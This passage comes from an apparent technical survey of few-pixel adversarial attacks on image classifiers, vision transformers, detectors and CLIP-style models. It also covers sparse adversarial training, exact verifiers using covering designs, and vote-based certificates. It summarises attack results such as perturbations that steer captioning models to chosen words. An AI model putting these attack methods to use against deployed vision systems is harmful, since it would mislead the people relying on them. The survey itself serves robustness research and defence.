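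The gap is far larger on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. With 200 pixels placed anywhere, sparse-AutoAttack reduced an sAT network's accuracy from 86.2% to 61.2%. With two squares of 10 by 10 pixels, which also cover at most 200 pixels, it reduced accuracy to 10.0%. Projected sPGD alone caused nearly all of that drop, probably because training had not made the network's gradients misleading for squares. The network's true robust accuracy at 200 pixels is therefore 10% or less.

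Zhong and Liu also trained networks on traffic signs, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Changing 600 pixels (1.2%) cut a standard network's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.3%, but left an sAT network at 85.4%. They did not report a test with squares on the traffic signs, so the 85.4% could be inflated in the same way.

### Cheaper training

Running 20 rounds of sPGD for every batch makes training slow. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried a single round instead. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 36.2% to zero for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

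A similar failure occurs in training against ℓ∞ attacks, usually because the single step changes the values by the wrong amount. Here, the one-step attack picked the wrong pixels. When the researchers weakened its perturbations by various degrees, the network made few new errors, but sparse-AutoAttack, which chose very different pixels, fooled it every time. Remedies that adjust the size of the change therefore did little.

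The loss in sparse training also jumps as the network's parameters change, because a small adjustment can make a completely different set of pixels the most harmful. Zhong and colleagues smoothed the loss by replacing the fixed training labels with softer ones based on the network's earlier predictions, and by adding random noise to the pictures. With these additions, one-round sTRADES reached 63.0% at 20 pixels after 50 minutes of training, compared with 61.7% after five and a half hours for the original.

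The same additions raised the 20-round version to 65.5%, but its accuracy before the attack was 82.2% instead of 89.8%. All these results come from sparse-AutoAttack choosing pixels freely, so an attack using squares might lower them too.

### Vision transformers

GRS's designers also tested XCiT, a vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, GRS left it with 44.6% robust accuracy at 20 pixels, 26.4% at 50 and 14.5% at 100. Three convolutional networks with the same kind of training kept only 4.0% to 7.7% at 50 pixels.

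On XCiT, the gradient-based attack was stronger than random search. With 50 pixels, projected sPGD reduced accuracy to 30.5% and Sparse-RS to 40.3%, whereas Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on sAT. Testing with random search alone would have made XCiT look considerably more robust than it is.

XCiT's lead doesn't show that transformers in general resist few-pixel attacks. The networks also differ in accuracy and training details, and the gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where GRS at 20 pixels left an XCiT with 8.5% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained convolutional networks with 3.1% to 5.0%. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) warns that early claims of robust transformers often relied on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. When researchers matched size and training, convolutional networks did as well or better against PGD.

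Other attacks also work on transformers. *GreedyPixel* reports high success rates on ViT-Base, a common transformer. *RLGPA* (2026) describes SparseEvo, an evolutionary search that gets only the predicted label from the classifier, as effective on both transformers and convolutional networks.

### Object detectors and models that use language

An object detector has to find and label every object in a picture, so an attack may aim to make it miss an object, mislabel one or report one that isn't there. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) attacks three detectors, YOLO, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, by altering small sets of pixels that are enough for a detection. It compares the attacks by the ℓ2 size of their changes, which can't be converted into a pixel count.

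A vision-language model of the CLIP type can classify a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class and choosing the closest match. In *XSPA*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked four such models using 300 photographs and 80 possible labels. They changed 1,532 pixels in each 384-by-384-pixel picture (1.04%), all on two crossing lines, and limited how much each pixel's values could change.

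| Model | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 41% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 61% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 64% |

The perturbations that Hu and colleagues computed on one CLIP-style model also affected models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. As judged by GPT-4, caption consistency fell by up to 58.6 percentage points and the share of correct answers by up to 44.25.

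These results are a poor guide to the minimum because the attack could not choose its pixels or change them fully, and it had no gradients for the models it targeted. An attack without those limits would probably need far fewer than 1,532 pixels. The ImageNet results for XCiT suggest trying budgets in the tens or hundreds.

*CaptionFool* (2026) attempts something harder, making a captioning model produce chosen words for pictures not used to design the perturbation. Changing 7 of the picture's 577 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels, was enough. That is about 1,800 pixels, or 1.2% of the picture. A version that scattered its changes to look more natural had to alter 25% to 35% of the pixels for similar success. As with the squares, the smaller count is the relevant one, because a pixel budget allows any choice of pixels, including seven whole patches.

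## Proving that fewer pixels cannot be enough

An attack may succeed on a picture even after many others have failed. Zhong and Liu's squares, for example, worked on pictures where their other attacks had not. A certificate rules this out because it covers every change within the budget, including those nobody has tried.

The obvious way to get a certificate is to try every possible change. For one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, this takes about 17 billion queries, which is slow but possible. For five pixels, there are about 9 × 10¹² sets of pixels, and each set allows about 10³⁶ combinations of colours. Trying only the eight extreme colours, as CornerSearch does, would cut the combinations per set to 32,768, but it would not be a proof, because the margin can be positive at all the extremes and still drop below zero at some colour in between.

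### Bounding all the colours at once

A verifier calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take, instead of trying colours one by one. The unit in the earlier example adds the brightness of two black pixels, subtracts 1.5 and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The network then subtracts four times this output from the margin. If each pixel can have any brightness from 0 to 1, the result lies between −1.5 and 0.5, the output lies between 0 and 0.5, and the margin falls by at most 2. If the margin was 3, it stays at 1 or above, which proves that no recolouring of the two pixels changes the label.

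In a deep network, such ranges become too wide. Suppose two units both output the brightness of the same pixel, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the two ranges only show that it lies between −1 and 1. Verifiers reduce this error by bounding each unit with a linear function of the pixels instead of two fixed numbers, so that equal terms can cancel. Some error remains, because a straight line can't follow the bend in a unit that outputs zero for every negative sum. A margin bound below zero therefore doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists, since the bound may just be too loose.

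Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can settle these cases exactly, but it is much slower. It adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each unit is active, and a solver searches the combinations until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

### Covering many small sets with a few large ones

If a verifier proves that 50 pixels can take any colours without changing the label, it has also proved this for each of the 2.1 million sets of five pixels among them. To certify a picture against changes to any five pixels, it therefore needs a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of five lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design.

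For example, suppose a picture has seven pixels and the attacker can change any two. There are 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three cover them all:

*{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.*

If the verifier proves all seven blocks safe, it needs only seven checks instead of 21. Suppose it fails on {2,4,6}. The bound may be too loose, or the classifier may err only when all three pixels change, which the attacker isn't allowed to do. The verifier therefore splits the block into its three pairs and checks each one, bringing the total to ten checks. If the check on {4,6} also fails, a MILP solver decides that pair exactly.

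Larger blocks can save a lot of work. An MNIST digit has 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, and covering them all takes at least 1.15 million blocks of 50 pixels, or at least about 32,000 blocks of 100. Real designs need more because their blocks overlap. But larger blocks are harder to prove safe, and the verifier has to split every block on which it fails.

Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented a verifier of this kind, Calzone, at the programming conference SPLASH (2023). *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that Calzone chooses block sizes by sampling blocks of each size, measuring how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes, and calculating which sizes should give the shortest total time. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents Calzone's successor, CoVerD, which can start with blocks of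 different sizes and picks the design predicted to need the least computation. Given enough time, both programs will either prove a picture safe or find an adversarial example.

### Exact results for one pixel

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports Calzone's results for one changed pixel on the first 100 test images of each dataset. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing, the same size as MNIST digits.

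| Pictures | Networks | Correctly classified | Proved safe against one changed pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 94–99 | 93–97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 83 and 86 | 75 and 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 70 | 61 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, changing one pixel can therefore fool at most 9 of the 70 correctly classified pictures (13%), whatever the attack. Su and colleagues fooled their three networks on 23% to 35% of such pictures. The two results don't conflict, because Calzone's CIFAR-10 network was a different one, smaller and adversarially trained.

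Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also improved the bounds that CoVerD uses. The original bounds allow every pixel in a block to change at once, although the attacker can change only a few of them. For a linear function, the worst case with at most k changed pixels is the sum of the k largest possible effects, as it was for the linear classifier earlier.

In one example, a unit has the value 3.95, and three inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Its lower bound is −12 if all three can change, but −10.6 if only two can. Repeating the calculation through the rest of the small network raises the final bound from −1 to 0.05, which is above zero, so the proof succeeds.

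This bound is still too loose to certify most whole pictures directly. When any one pixel could change, it proved 94 MNIST digits safe on one network but none on another, and none of the Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 pictures. It was much more useful within CoVerD's blocks, which contain at most 200 pixels. There it made CoVerD run 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests, which allowed up to five hours per picture on eight graphics processors.

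### Proofs and attacks on the same networks

FocusBranch, the verifier of Deng and colleagues, can also split the problem by individual pixels. If up to five pixels of an MNIST digit may change, it can take each of the 784 pixels in turn and consider every change that includes that pixel and up to four others. If the bounds prove 774 of these cases safe, any harmful set must lie within the other ten pixels, which contain only 252 sets of five. FocusBranch tests a sample of cases to predict whether this approach, a covering design or a mixture will be fastest.

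Deng and colleagues first ran the σ-zero attack, then tried to prove that the pictures on which it had failed were safe. For CIFAR-10, they took the attack results from earlier work. They allowed 30 minutes per picture on most networks and used a machine with four graphics processors.

| Network | Budget | Fooled | Proved safe | Neither | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 512 units | 3 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.3 seconds |
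| | 5 | 43 | 52 | 5 | 18 seconds |
| | 6 | 54 | 29 | 17 | 54 seconds |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 units | 5 | 27 | 67 | 0 | 49 seconds |
| | 6 | 32 | 55 | 7 | 131 seconds |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 4,504 units | 3 | 18 | 68 | 0 | 17 seconds |
| | 5 | 32 | 32 | 22 | 305 seconds |
| | 6 | 39 | 4 | 43 | 602 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 units | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 302 seconds |

The counts exclude pictures that the network misclassified before any pixels were changed. The first network, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, was trained to resist changes to a few pixels. It labelled all 100 test digits correctly. At least 52 of them need six or more changed pixels to fool it, and six are enough for at least 54, so the median minimum is exactly six. Attacks alone could have shown only that the median was at most six.

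The proofs also show whether an attack missed any adversarial examples, which can rarely be checked. On 11 of the 13 networks, FocusBranch proved that changing three pixels was not enough for any picture on which σ-zero had failed. So σ-zero had found an adversarial example for every picture that had one at that budget. This result doesn't extend to the robust CIFAR-10 networks, where other attacks beat σ-zero at a budget of 20 pixels.

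When up to five pixels could change, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 pictures safe, compared with 100 for CoVerD and 375 for the improved CoVerD, which uses Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds. Much of this gain may come from more efficient computation rather than the new way of splitting. On one MNIST network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 pictures safe, and it still proved 56 when Deng and colleagues restricted it to covering designs. The improved CoVerD splits in essentially the same way as this restricted version but proved only 31. FocusBranch, unlike the improved CoVerD, can process many cases in one batch.

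Network size remains the main obstacle. The largest network in these tests had 34,688 units, while a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has roughly half a million. Deng and colleagues tried only ten digits on that largest network, allowing up to three pixels to change. They proved eight of the nine correctly classified digits safe, in 13 minutes on average. They also tried only ten pictures and three pixels on their much smaller CIFAR-10 network, because the bounds were already so loose that they relied mostly on the MILP solver.

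### Voting on pictures with most pixels hidden

Another approach is to build a classifier that is easier to certify. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make many copies of a picture, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels. A base network classifies every copy, and the label with the most votes wins. If an attacker changes a few pixels, most copies show none of them, so their votes stay the same.

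The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the picture has d pixels, each copy shows s of them, and the attacker changes k. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. There are C(d, s) possible copies, and C(d − k, s) of them show only unchanged pixels. The probability that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is therefore

*Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s) / C(d, s).*

No label can gain or lose more than this share, Δ, of the votes. If the winner has more than 50% + Δ of the votes, it keeps more than half after the attack, so no other label can overtake it.

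For an MNIST digit with 45 of its 784 pixels shown, Δ is 5.7% for one changed pixel and 37.8% for eight. A label with more than 87.8% of the votes is therefore safe against any eight changed pixels. For 12 pixels, Δ is 51.1% and even a unanimous vote isn't enough, so with 45 pixels shown this rule can never certify more than 11 changed pixels, however good the base network is.

There are too many possible copies to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimated the votes from samples. They used 1,000 copies to find the likely winner and another 10,000 to put a lower limit on its share of the votes. Their certificates therefore hold with 95% confidence for each picture, while the proofs from Calzone and its successors don't depend on sampling.

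Showing fewer pixels lowers Δ but gives the base network less information. With five pixels shown, the MNIST classifier was right only 32% of the time. With 100 shown, it was right 98.8% of the time, but the median certificate was only four pixels. The table gives settings between these extremes, with the accuracy of a typical ordinary network for comparison.

| Pictures | Pixels shown | Accuracy of the vote | Ordinary accuracy | Median certificate |
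|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

The medians cover the whole test set, with misclassified pictures ranked below zero. On ImageNet, with 500 pixels shown, accuracy was 52.8% and the median certificate across the whole test set was zero, but the median among pictures with a certificate was 63 pixels. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) warns that a median captures only a small part of the curve of certified accuracy at each budget.

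The base network's input must also show which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi encode each grey pixel as two numbers, its brightness and 1 minus its brightness, and a hidden pixel as two zeros. In a rival method from the same year, Lee and colleagues replaced most of the values with random ones, so the input did not show which values were real. Their median certificates were four pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet.

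### Getting more from the votes

The 50% rule is stricter than necessary when the losing votes are divided among several labels. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) estimates the shares of all the labels together and requires only that the gap between the top two exceed 2Δ. Suppose a CIFAR-10 label has 70% of the votes, its closest rival has 10%, and each copy shows 50 pixels. The 50% rule requires Δ to be below 20%, which certifies four changed pixels, while the gap rule allows any Δ below 30%, which certifies seven.

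The gain was much smaller in their tests on 500 pictures from each collection. At five changed pixels, certified accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues also refined the formula to account for the finite number of possible copies, but this made a negligible difference. More importantly, they showed that nobody can certify more pixels from the vote shares without further assumptions about the base network.

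With five pixels changed, the correct label was also certified to stay among the top three for 78.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.2% of the ImageNet pictures. These figures are higher partly because keeping a label in the top three is easier than keeping it first, so they don't measure how hard it is to change the predicted label.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, removed the random sampling. They divide the pixels among many small networks, giving each pixel to exactly one network, and the networks vote on the label. Changing k pixels can therefore change at most k votes. If 70 of 115 networks vote "cat", 43 vote "dog" and two vote for other labels, an attacker who switches 13 votes from "cat" to "dog" still leaves "cat" ahead by 57 to 56, so changing any 13 pixels cannot change the prediction.

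Under this rule, votes for labels outside the top two don't help protect the winner. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore added a second round in which every network chooses between those two. On CIFAR-10, this raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST median | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random copies, Jia and colleagues' bound | 10 | 64.7% | 10 | 93.1% |
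| Separate networks, two rounds | 13 | 62.4% | 12 | 87.2% |
| Separate networks, set for a median of 10 | 10 | 75.0% | 10 | 96.1% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with random copies because the medians are equal, and there the separate networks are more accurate on both collections. The separate networks also took 0.007 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with 5.4 seconds for the random copies. But accuracy falls as the certificates get larger. To reach a median of 13 on CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 115 networks, each seeing only about nine pixels.

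Levine and Feizi had reached a median of 7 with 78% accuracy. The later test raised the median for random copies to 10, but it left only 15 pixels visible in each copy, and accuracy fell to 65%. The tighter bound therefore doesn't explain all of the increase.

Hammoudeh and Lowd used 180 networks to certify 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures against any 25 changed pixels. If the changes must form a 5-by-5 square, there are only 784 positions to consider instead of about 10⁵⁰ sets of pixels. A method designed for such patches certified 60% of pictures, but that figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can scatter the changes.

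### The gap between the proved and attacked counts

Levine and Feizi also ran the pointwise attack on the MNIST classifier they had certified, and it changed a median of 31 pixels on 275 digits. The median certificate was eight pixels, so the true median minimum is probably between 9 and 31. The same attack needed nine pixels on an ordinary network, which suggests that voting makes the classifier harder to fool.

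Both ends of this range could be far from the true value. The formula covers the worst case, in which every copy with even one changed pixel switches to the worst possible label, but a real base network given 44 unchanged pixels and one changed pixel will often give the same label as before. The attack has no gradients to follow and uses only estimates of the vote shares, so a better search might need far fewer than 31 pixels. Levine and Feizi also counted the attack as successful when the vote was too close for the classifier to give an answer, which makes the attack's pixel count lower than if they had counted only wrong labels.

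"Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation" certifies a classifier against changes to eight pixels, and the attack needed almost four times as many to fool that classifier. The paper argues that the certificate is tight because eight is close to the nine pixels needed to attack an ordinary network, but that network is not the classifier it certified.

Two results on CIFAR-10 that appear to conflict are about different classifiers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* fooled an ordinary ResNet-18 on a typical picture by changing three pixels, while Hammoudeh and Lowd certified a typical picture against changes to 13. Their certificate covers the vote of 115 small networks and does not apply to a ResNet-18 that takes the whole picture as input.

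A certificate for the vote also doesn't protect the base network when someone uses that network alone. When the network receives the whole picture, s equals d, so every copy includes the changed pixels, Δ is 100%, and the formula guarantees nothing. One changed pixel might be enough to fool the network, and ruling that out would require running an exact verifier on the network itself.

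## Why a few pixels can be enough

Changing three pixels fools a standard CIFAR-10 network on a typical picture, but fooling the linear classifier in the earlier example required changing 200 of its 1,024 pixels when all its weights had the same size. An explanation should account for both that gap and the differences between networks, since training against sparse attacks can raise the number of pixels needed about tenfold.

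### Flat boundaries in a space with many directions

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, start with a space that flat boundaries divide into cells, each of which can have its own label. Suppose a grey picture has only three pixels, x, y and z, and there are two boundaries. The signs of two sums determine which side of each boundary the picture is on:

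*A = 2x + y − z + 0.2 and B = x − 3y − 2z + 4.*

With all three pixels at 0.5, A is 1.2 and B is 2. An attacker wants to reach the cell where A is negative and B is positive. Lowering y reduces A and raises B, so lowering y far enough will reach this cell without changing the other pixels. Lowering it by 1.5 gives A = −0.3 and B = 6.5.

Changing a single pixel is enough whenever its weights have the right combination of signs. With m boundaries there are 2^m combinations, so if the signs are random, a suitable pixel probably exists once the picture has more than 2^m values. For 20 boundaries, which can create over a million cells, that is about a million values. If the attacker can change two pixels, the picture can be far smaller. The attacker can produce 2m combinations from each pair by changing the two pixels in different proportions, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the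 number of values. About √(2^m/m) values should therefore be enough, or roughly 230 for 20 boundaries.

Shamir and colleagues could not prove this second estimate, because different pairs produce some of the same combinations. In a test with random weights, 20 boundaries and 250 values, the pairs covered about 35% of the combinations, half as many as independent pairs would have covered. The share rose quickly towards 100% as they added values. The result applies to typical boundaries. One can design two cells so that moving between them requires changing every value, but this takes two boundaries per value.

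The argument also assumes that pixel values can change without limit. In the example, y fell from 0.5 to −1, which is not a valid pixel value. Within the valid range, changing any one of the three pixels leaves A at 0.2 or more, so the attacker has to turn both x and y black, which gives A = −0.3 and B = 3.

### From boundaries to a network with ten classes

Many networks are linear within each of a huge number of regions. For a network with m classes, Shamir and colleagues therefore try to change just m values until all m scores match those of a picture with the target label:

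1. Draw a straight line from the original picture to any picture with the target label, and record the network's scores along it.
2. Choose m values in the original picture and freeze the rest.
3. Move the chosen values so that the scores follow the recorded path. Within one linear region, this means solving m equations with m unknowns.
4. When a unit switches on or off, the equations change. Solve the new ones and continue until the scores match.

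The method may cross thousands of regions, but it keeps changing the same values, so the number of changed values stays at m. The argument therefore works for pixel counts but not for ℓ2 distance, where many small steps can add up to a large change.

The method can get stuck at a point where a unit switches, if the solution on each side leads back to that point. Allowing one more value to change gives a whole line of solutions, some of which lead past it, so the predicted number of changed values is m + 1. Shamir and colleagues could not rule out an endless series of ever-smaller steps.

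They tested the method on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units and an accuracy of 95.72%. They selected the 11 pixels that varied most across the training pictures and ran the method 1,000 times, with up to 2,000 steps per run. Many runs failed, but changing those 11 pixels eventually made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. When the target was a 3, all ten scores matched to two decimal places. The method found no successful changes with ten pixels.

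That demonstration involves only one digit and one small network. The proof also assumes that the equations always have a solution, on the grounds that a random matrix almost always has an inverse, but a network's matrices are not random in this sense. If only five units in some layer are active, the ten scores can move in at most five independent directions, whichever pixels the attacker chooses.

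Matching ten scores is also far more than an attacker needs. If pixel values are unlimited, raising one pixel in a linear classifier's input far enough produces the class with the largest weight on that pixel, and lowering it far enough produces the class with the smallest. If the weights are random, about one pixel in five can produce a given target class out of ten. The figure of m + 1 comes from requiring an exact match and isn't a minimum for changing the label.

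For pictures with valid values, m + 1 isn't a maximum either. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 33 pixels to reach the hardest target on MNIST, three times the predicted 11. A better attack might need fewer, but in the linear example, keeping values within the valid range raises the count from one pixel to 200. Shamir and colleagues suggest changing more pixels by smaller amounts to keep the values valid, but leave open how large this trade-off is.

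ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the predicted count is 1,001 values. Yet changing 50 pixels, or 150 values, makes a standard ResNet-50 misclassify nearly every picture. The number of classes may affect how many changes it takes to reach a particular label, but it doesn't explain why an untargeted attack needs so few pixels.

Shamir and colleagues also concluded that adversarial training should not affect whether these examples exist. Sparse training does raise the number of pixels that attacks need, but this doesn't refute their conclusion, because the training may only reduce the effect a pixel can have within the valid range. Hammoudeh and Lowd's voting classifier is a clearer exception, and it shows that having ten classes doesn't make a low pixel count unavoidable. For 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures, no change to 25 pixels can alter its label, however extreme the new values. Shamir and colleagues'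 argument doesn't apply to this classifier because it requires scores that change continuously, and the classifier's votes jump from one label to another.

### The dimpled manifold

Two years later, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an explanation based on how networks learn. They start from the observation that natural pictures occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. These pictures lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, which may have ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the whole space.

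In this account, training first pulls the boundary between two classes close to the whole surface. It then adds slight bends, the dimples, so that the boundary passes just below the pictures of one class and just above those of the other. Even if a cat picture is far from every guacamole picture along the surface, a short step off the surface crosses the boundary.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks with two or three inputs. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test pictures to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. They also approximated the surface of natural pictures with a network that compresses and reconstructs them, then restricted attacks to directions along the surface or away from it. Attacks away from the surface needed much smaller changes, which looked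 like noise. Attacks along it made visible changes, such as recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make it more like a bird.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the surface has a hundredth as many dimensions as the pixel space, on average 99% of a random change's squared length points away from the surface. The fact that adversarial changes mostly point away from the surface therefore doesn't distinguish them from random noise. An attack confined to the surface also has far fewer directions to choose from, so we would expect it to need a larger change even without dimples.

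A rival explanation is that networks learn real but fragile patterns that people don't notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT supported it in 2019 by training a network only on adversarial examples, each labeled with the wrong answer it was designed to produce. The network still classified many ordinary pictures correctly. Shamir and colleagues reply that the altered pictures form a shifted surface, and that learning their labels produces nearly the same boundary as before. They consider the two explanations compatible, but think adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples, whereas in the rival explanation it makes a network rely on different patterns.

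A later theoretical paper, *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), examines a simpler case in which the data lie on a flat surface and training changes only the first layer. It adjusts each unit's weights only in directions along the surface, so their random starting values in all other directions remain. This causes the weakness, because the network's scores can then change steeply off the surface, where there are no training pictures to correct them.

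The dimpled manifold model concerns ℓ2 distance and makes no prediction about pixel counts. A short ℓ2 distance does imply a small count, however, if the boundary is flat and all the weights have the same size:

*values to change = ℓ2 distance × √(number of values) / room for each value to move.*

In the earlier linear example, this gives 3.13 × 32 / 0.5 = 200, which is correct. For a colour CIFAR-10 picture 0.2 from the boundary, it gives 11 values if each value can move by the full range, and these fit into four pixels. Unequal weights would reduce the number further. So a boundary very close to natural pictures could explain pixel counts like those in the attacks, but only if it stays flat over the whole distance a pixel moves.

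### What high-dimensional geometry guarantees

Other researchers have asked how many changes are enough for *any* classifier, whatever its design. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied strings of n bits in which every string is equally likely. One of their results is:

*If a classifier errs on a share μ of all strings, with μ at most one half, then for at least half of all strings, changing at most √(n · ln(1/μ) / 2) bits produces an error.*

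A black-and-white picture the size of a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 bits, one per pixel. If a classifier errs on 1% of all such pictures, changing 49 bits is enough to make it err on half of all such pictures. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, changing 340 bits is enough.

The most robust classifier possible shows where the square root comes from. A random string of 1,024 bits has 512 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 16, which is half the square root of 1,024. Suppose the classifier is wrong only on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, those with about 475 or fewer. A typical string then has to lose about 37 ones to be misclassified. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other set of errors of the same size is harder to reach. The exact answer for large n is therefore about 1.17√n, smaller than the 1.52√n given by the formula above.

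The starting error also matters, so a fair comparison with real attacks should use the error rates of the attacked networks. The table does this, using the version for large n.

| Network | Error before | Error after | Bits by the theorem | Pixels changed by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 6% | 79% | 38 | 3 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 24% | 83% | 185 | 20 |

The attacks needed about a tenth as many changes. The theorem has to cover even the most robust classifier possible, whose errors all lie together in one region, and nothing suggests that a real network's errors are grouped this way. A bit also has only one other value, while an attacker can change a pixel to any of millions of colours.

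The theorem can't serve as a safe upper limit for photographs, because it deals with strings of random bits, which look like static. Diochnos and colleagues state that their results don't cover the distributions that produce images. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), by the same researchers, extends the work to inputs made of independent blocks, which could be whole colour pixels with any distribution of colours. With looser constants, the guarantee becomes 74 pixels for a picture of 1,024 pixels and an initial error of 1%. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave it to future work to find out whether real images behave similarly.

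Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the assumption of independence and kept all values within the valid range. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible pictures, they proved that changing k values causes an error with a probability of at least

*1 − 2U · e^(−k²/n).*

U measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over all possibilities, and changing 33 pixels of an MNIST-sized picture would then be enough to fool the classifier half the time. If every pixel used only half of its range, U would be 2^784 and the number needed would rise to 654 of the 784 pixels. If each used only a third, the formula would give no guarantee. Real pictures are so concentrated that a very robust classifier may be possible under the theorem.

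The same work helps separate the effect of picture size from that of complexity. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, giving 3,136 values, slightly more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture. The CIFAR-10 classifier was still fooled by changes of much smaller ℓ2 size, with and without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety within CIFAR-10's classes. CornerSearch likewise needed fewer pixels on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but colour and the choice of networks could also explain that difference.

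*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives an efficient algorithm for finding adversarial examples when the parts of the input are independent, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) improves the bounds. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even in convolutional networks with random weights, so training is not the only possible cause. None of this explains why changing as few as three pixels can be enough.

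### Following one pixel through a network

In a convolutional network, a change to one pixel can affect every part of the later layers. A 3-by-3 filter spreads the change by one position in each direction, so after 16 such layers it can reach a region 33 positions wide, which is wider than a CIFAR-10 picture. Only measurement can show whether the change is still strong by then.

Vargas and Su ran a ResNet on pictures before and after a one-pixel change and compared the outputs of its filters. For each layer and position, their propagation map records the largest difference over all the filters:

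*map(a, b) = max over filters of |original output − altered output| at position (a, b).*

In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot, spread from layer to layer and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some differences were nearly as large as the highest original output in their layer. A second version of the map, averaged over the filters, showed that the effect was concentrated in some filters.

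Failed changes affected the network in different ways. When the researchers moved the altered pixel in one picture, the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. In another picture, a failed change spread at least as strongly as the successful one and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%. In a third, the effect also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. The average difference in each layer was similar for successful and failed attacks.

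The maps show how one pixel can influence a whole network, but not why it changes the label. The label changes only if the difference in the last layer pushes the scores in a particular direction, and the maps record only the size of that difference. Vargas and Su suggest that a successful pixel draws the network's attention away from the object, but they didn't test this.

Their second experiment used 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The one-pixel attack fooled the ResNet on 1,638 of them and LeNet on 2,934. For each success, they applied the same change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels, and separately to a pixel chosen at random from the whole picture.

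| Position of the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight neighbours | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Anywhere in the picture | 4.9% | 3.1% |

On average, the same colour also fools the classifier at between two and three of the eight neighbouring pixels. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the picture that feed each unit, rather than in single pixels. They cite the similar rates on two very different networks as support.

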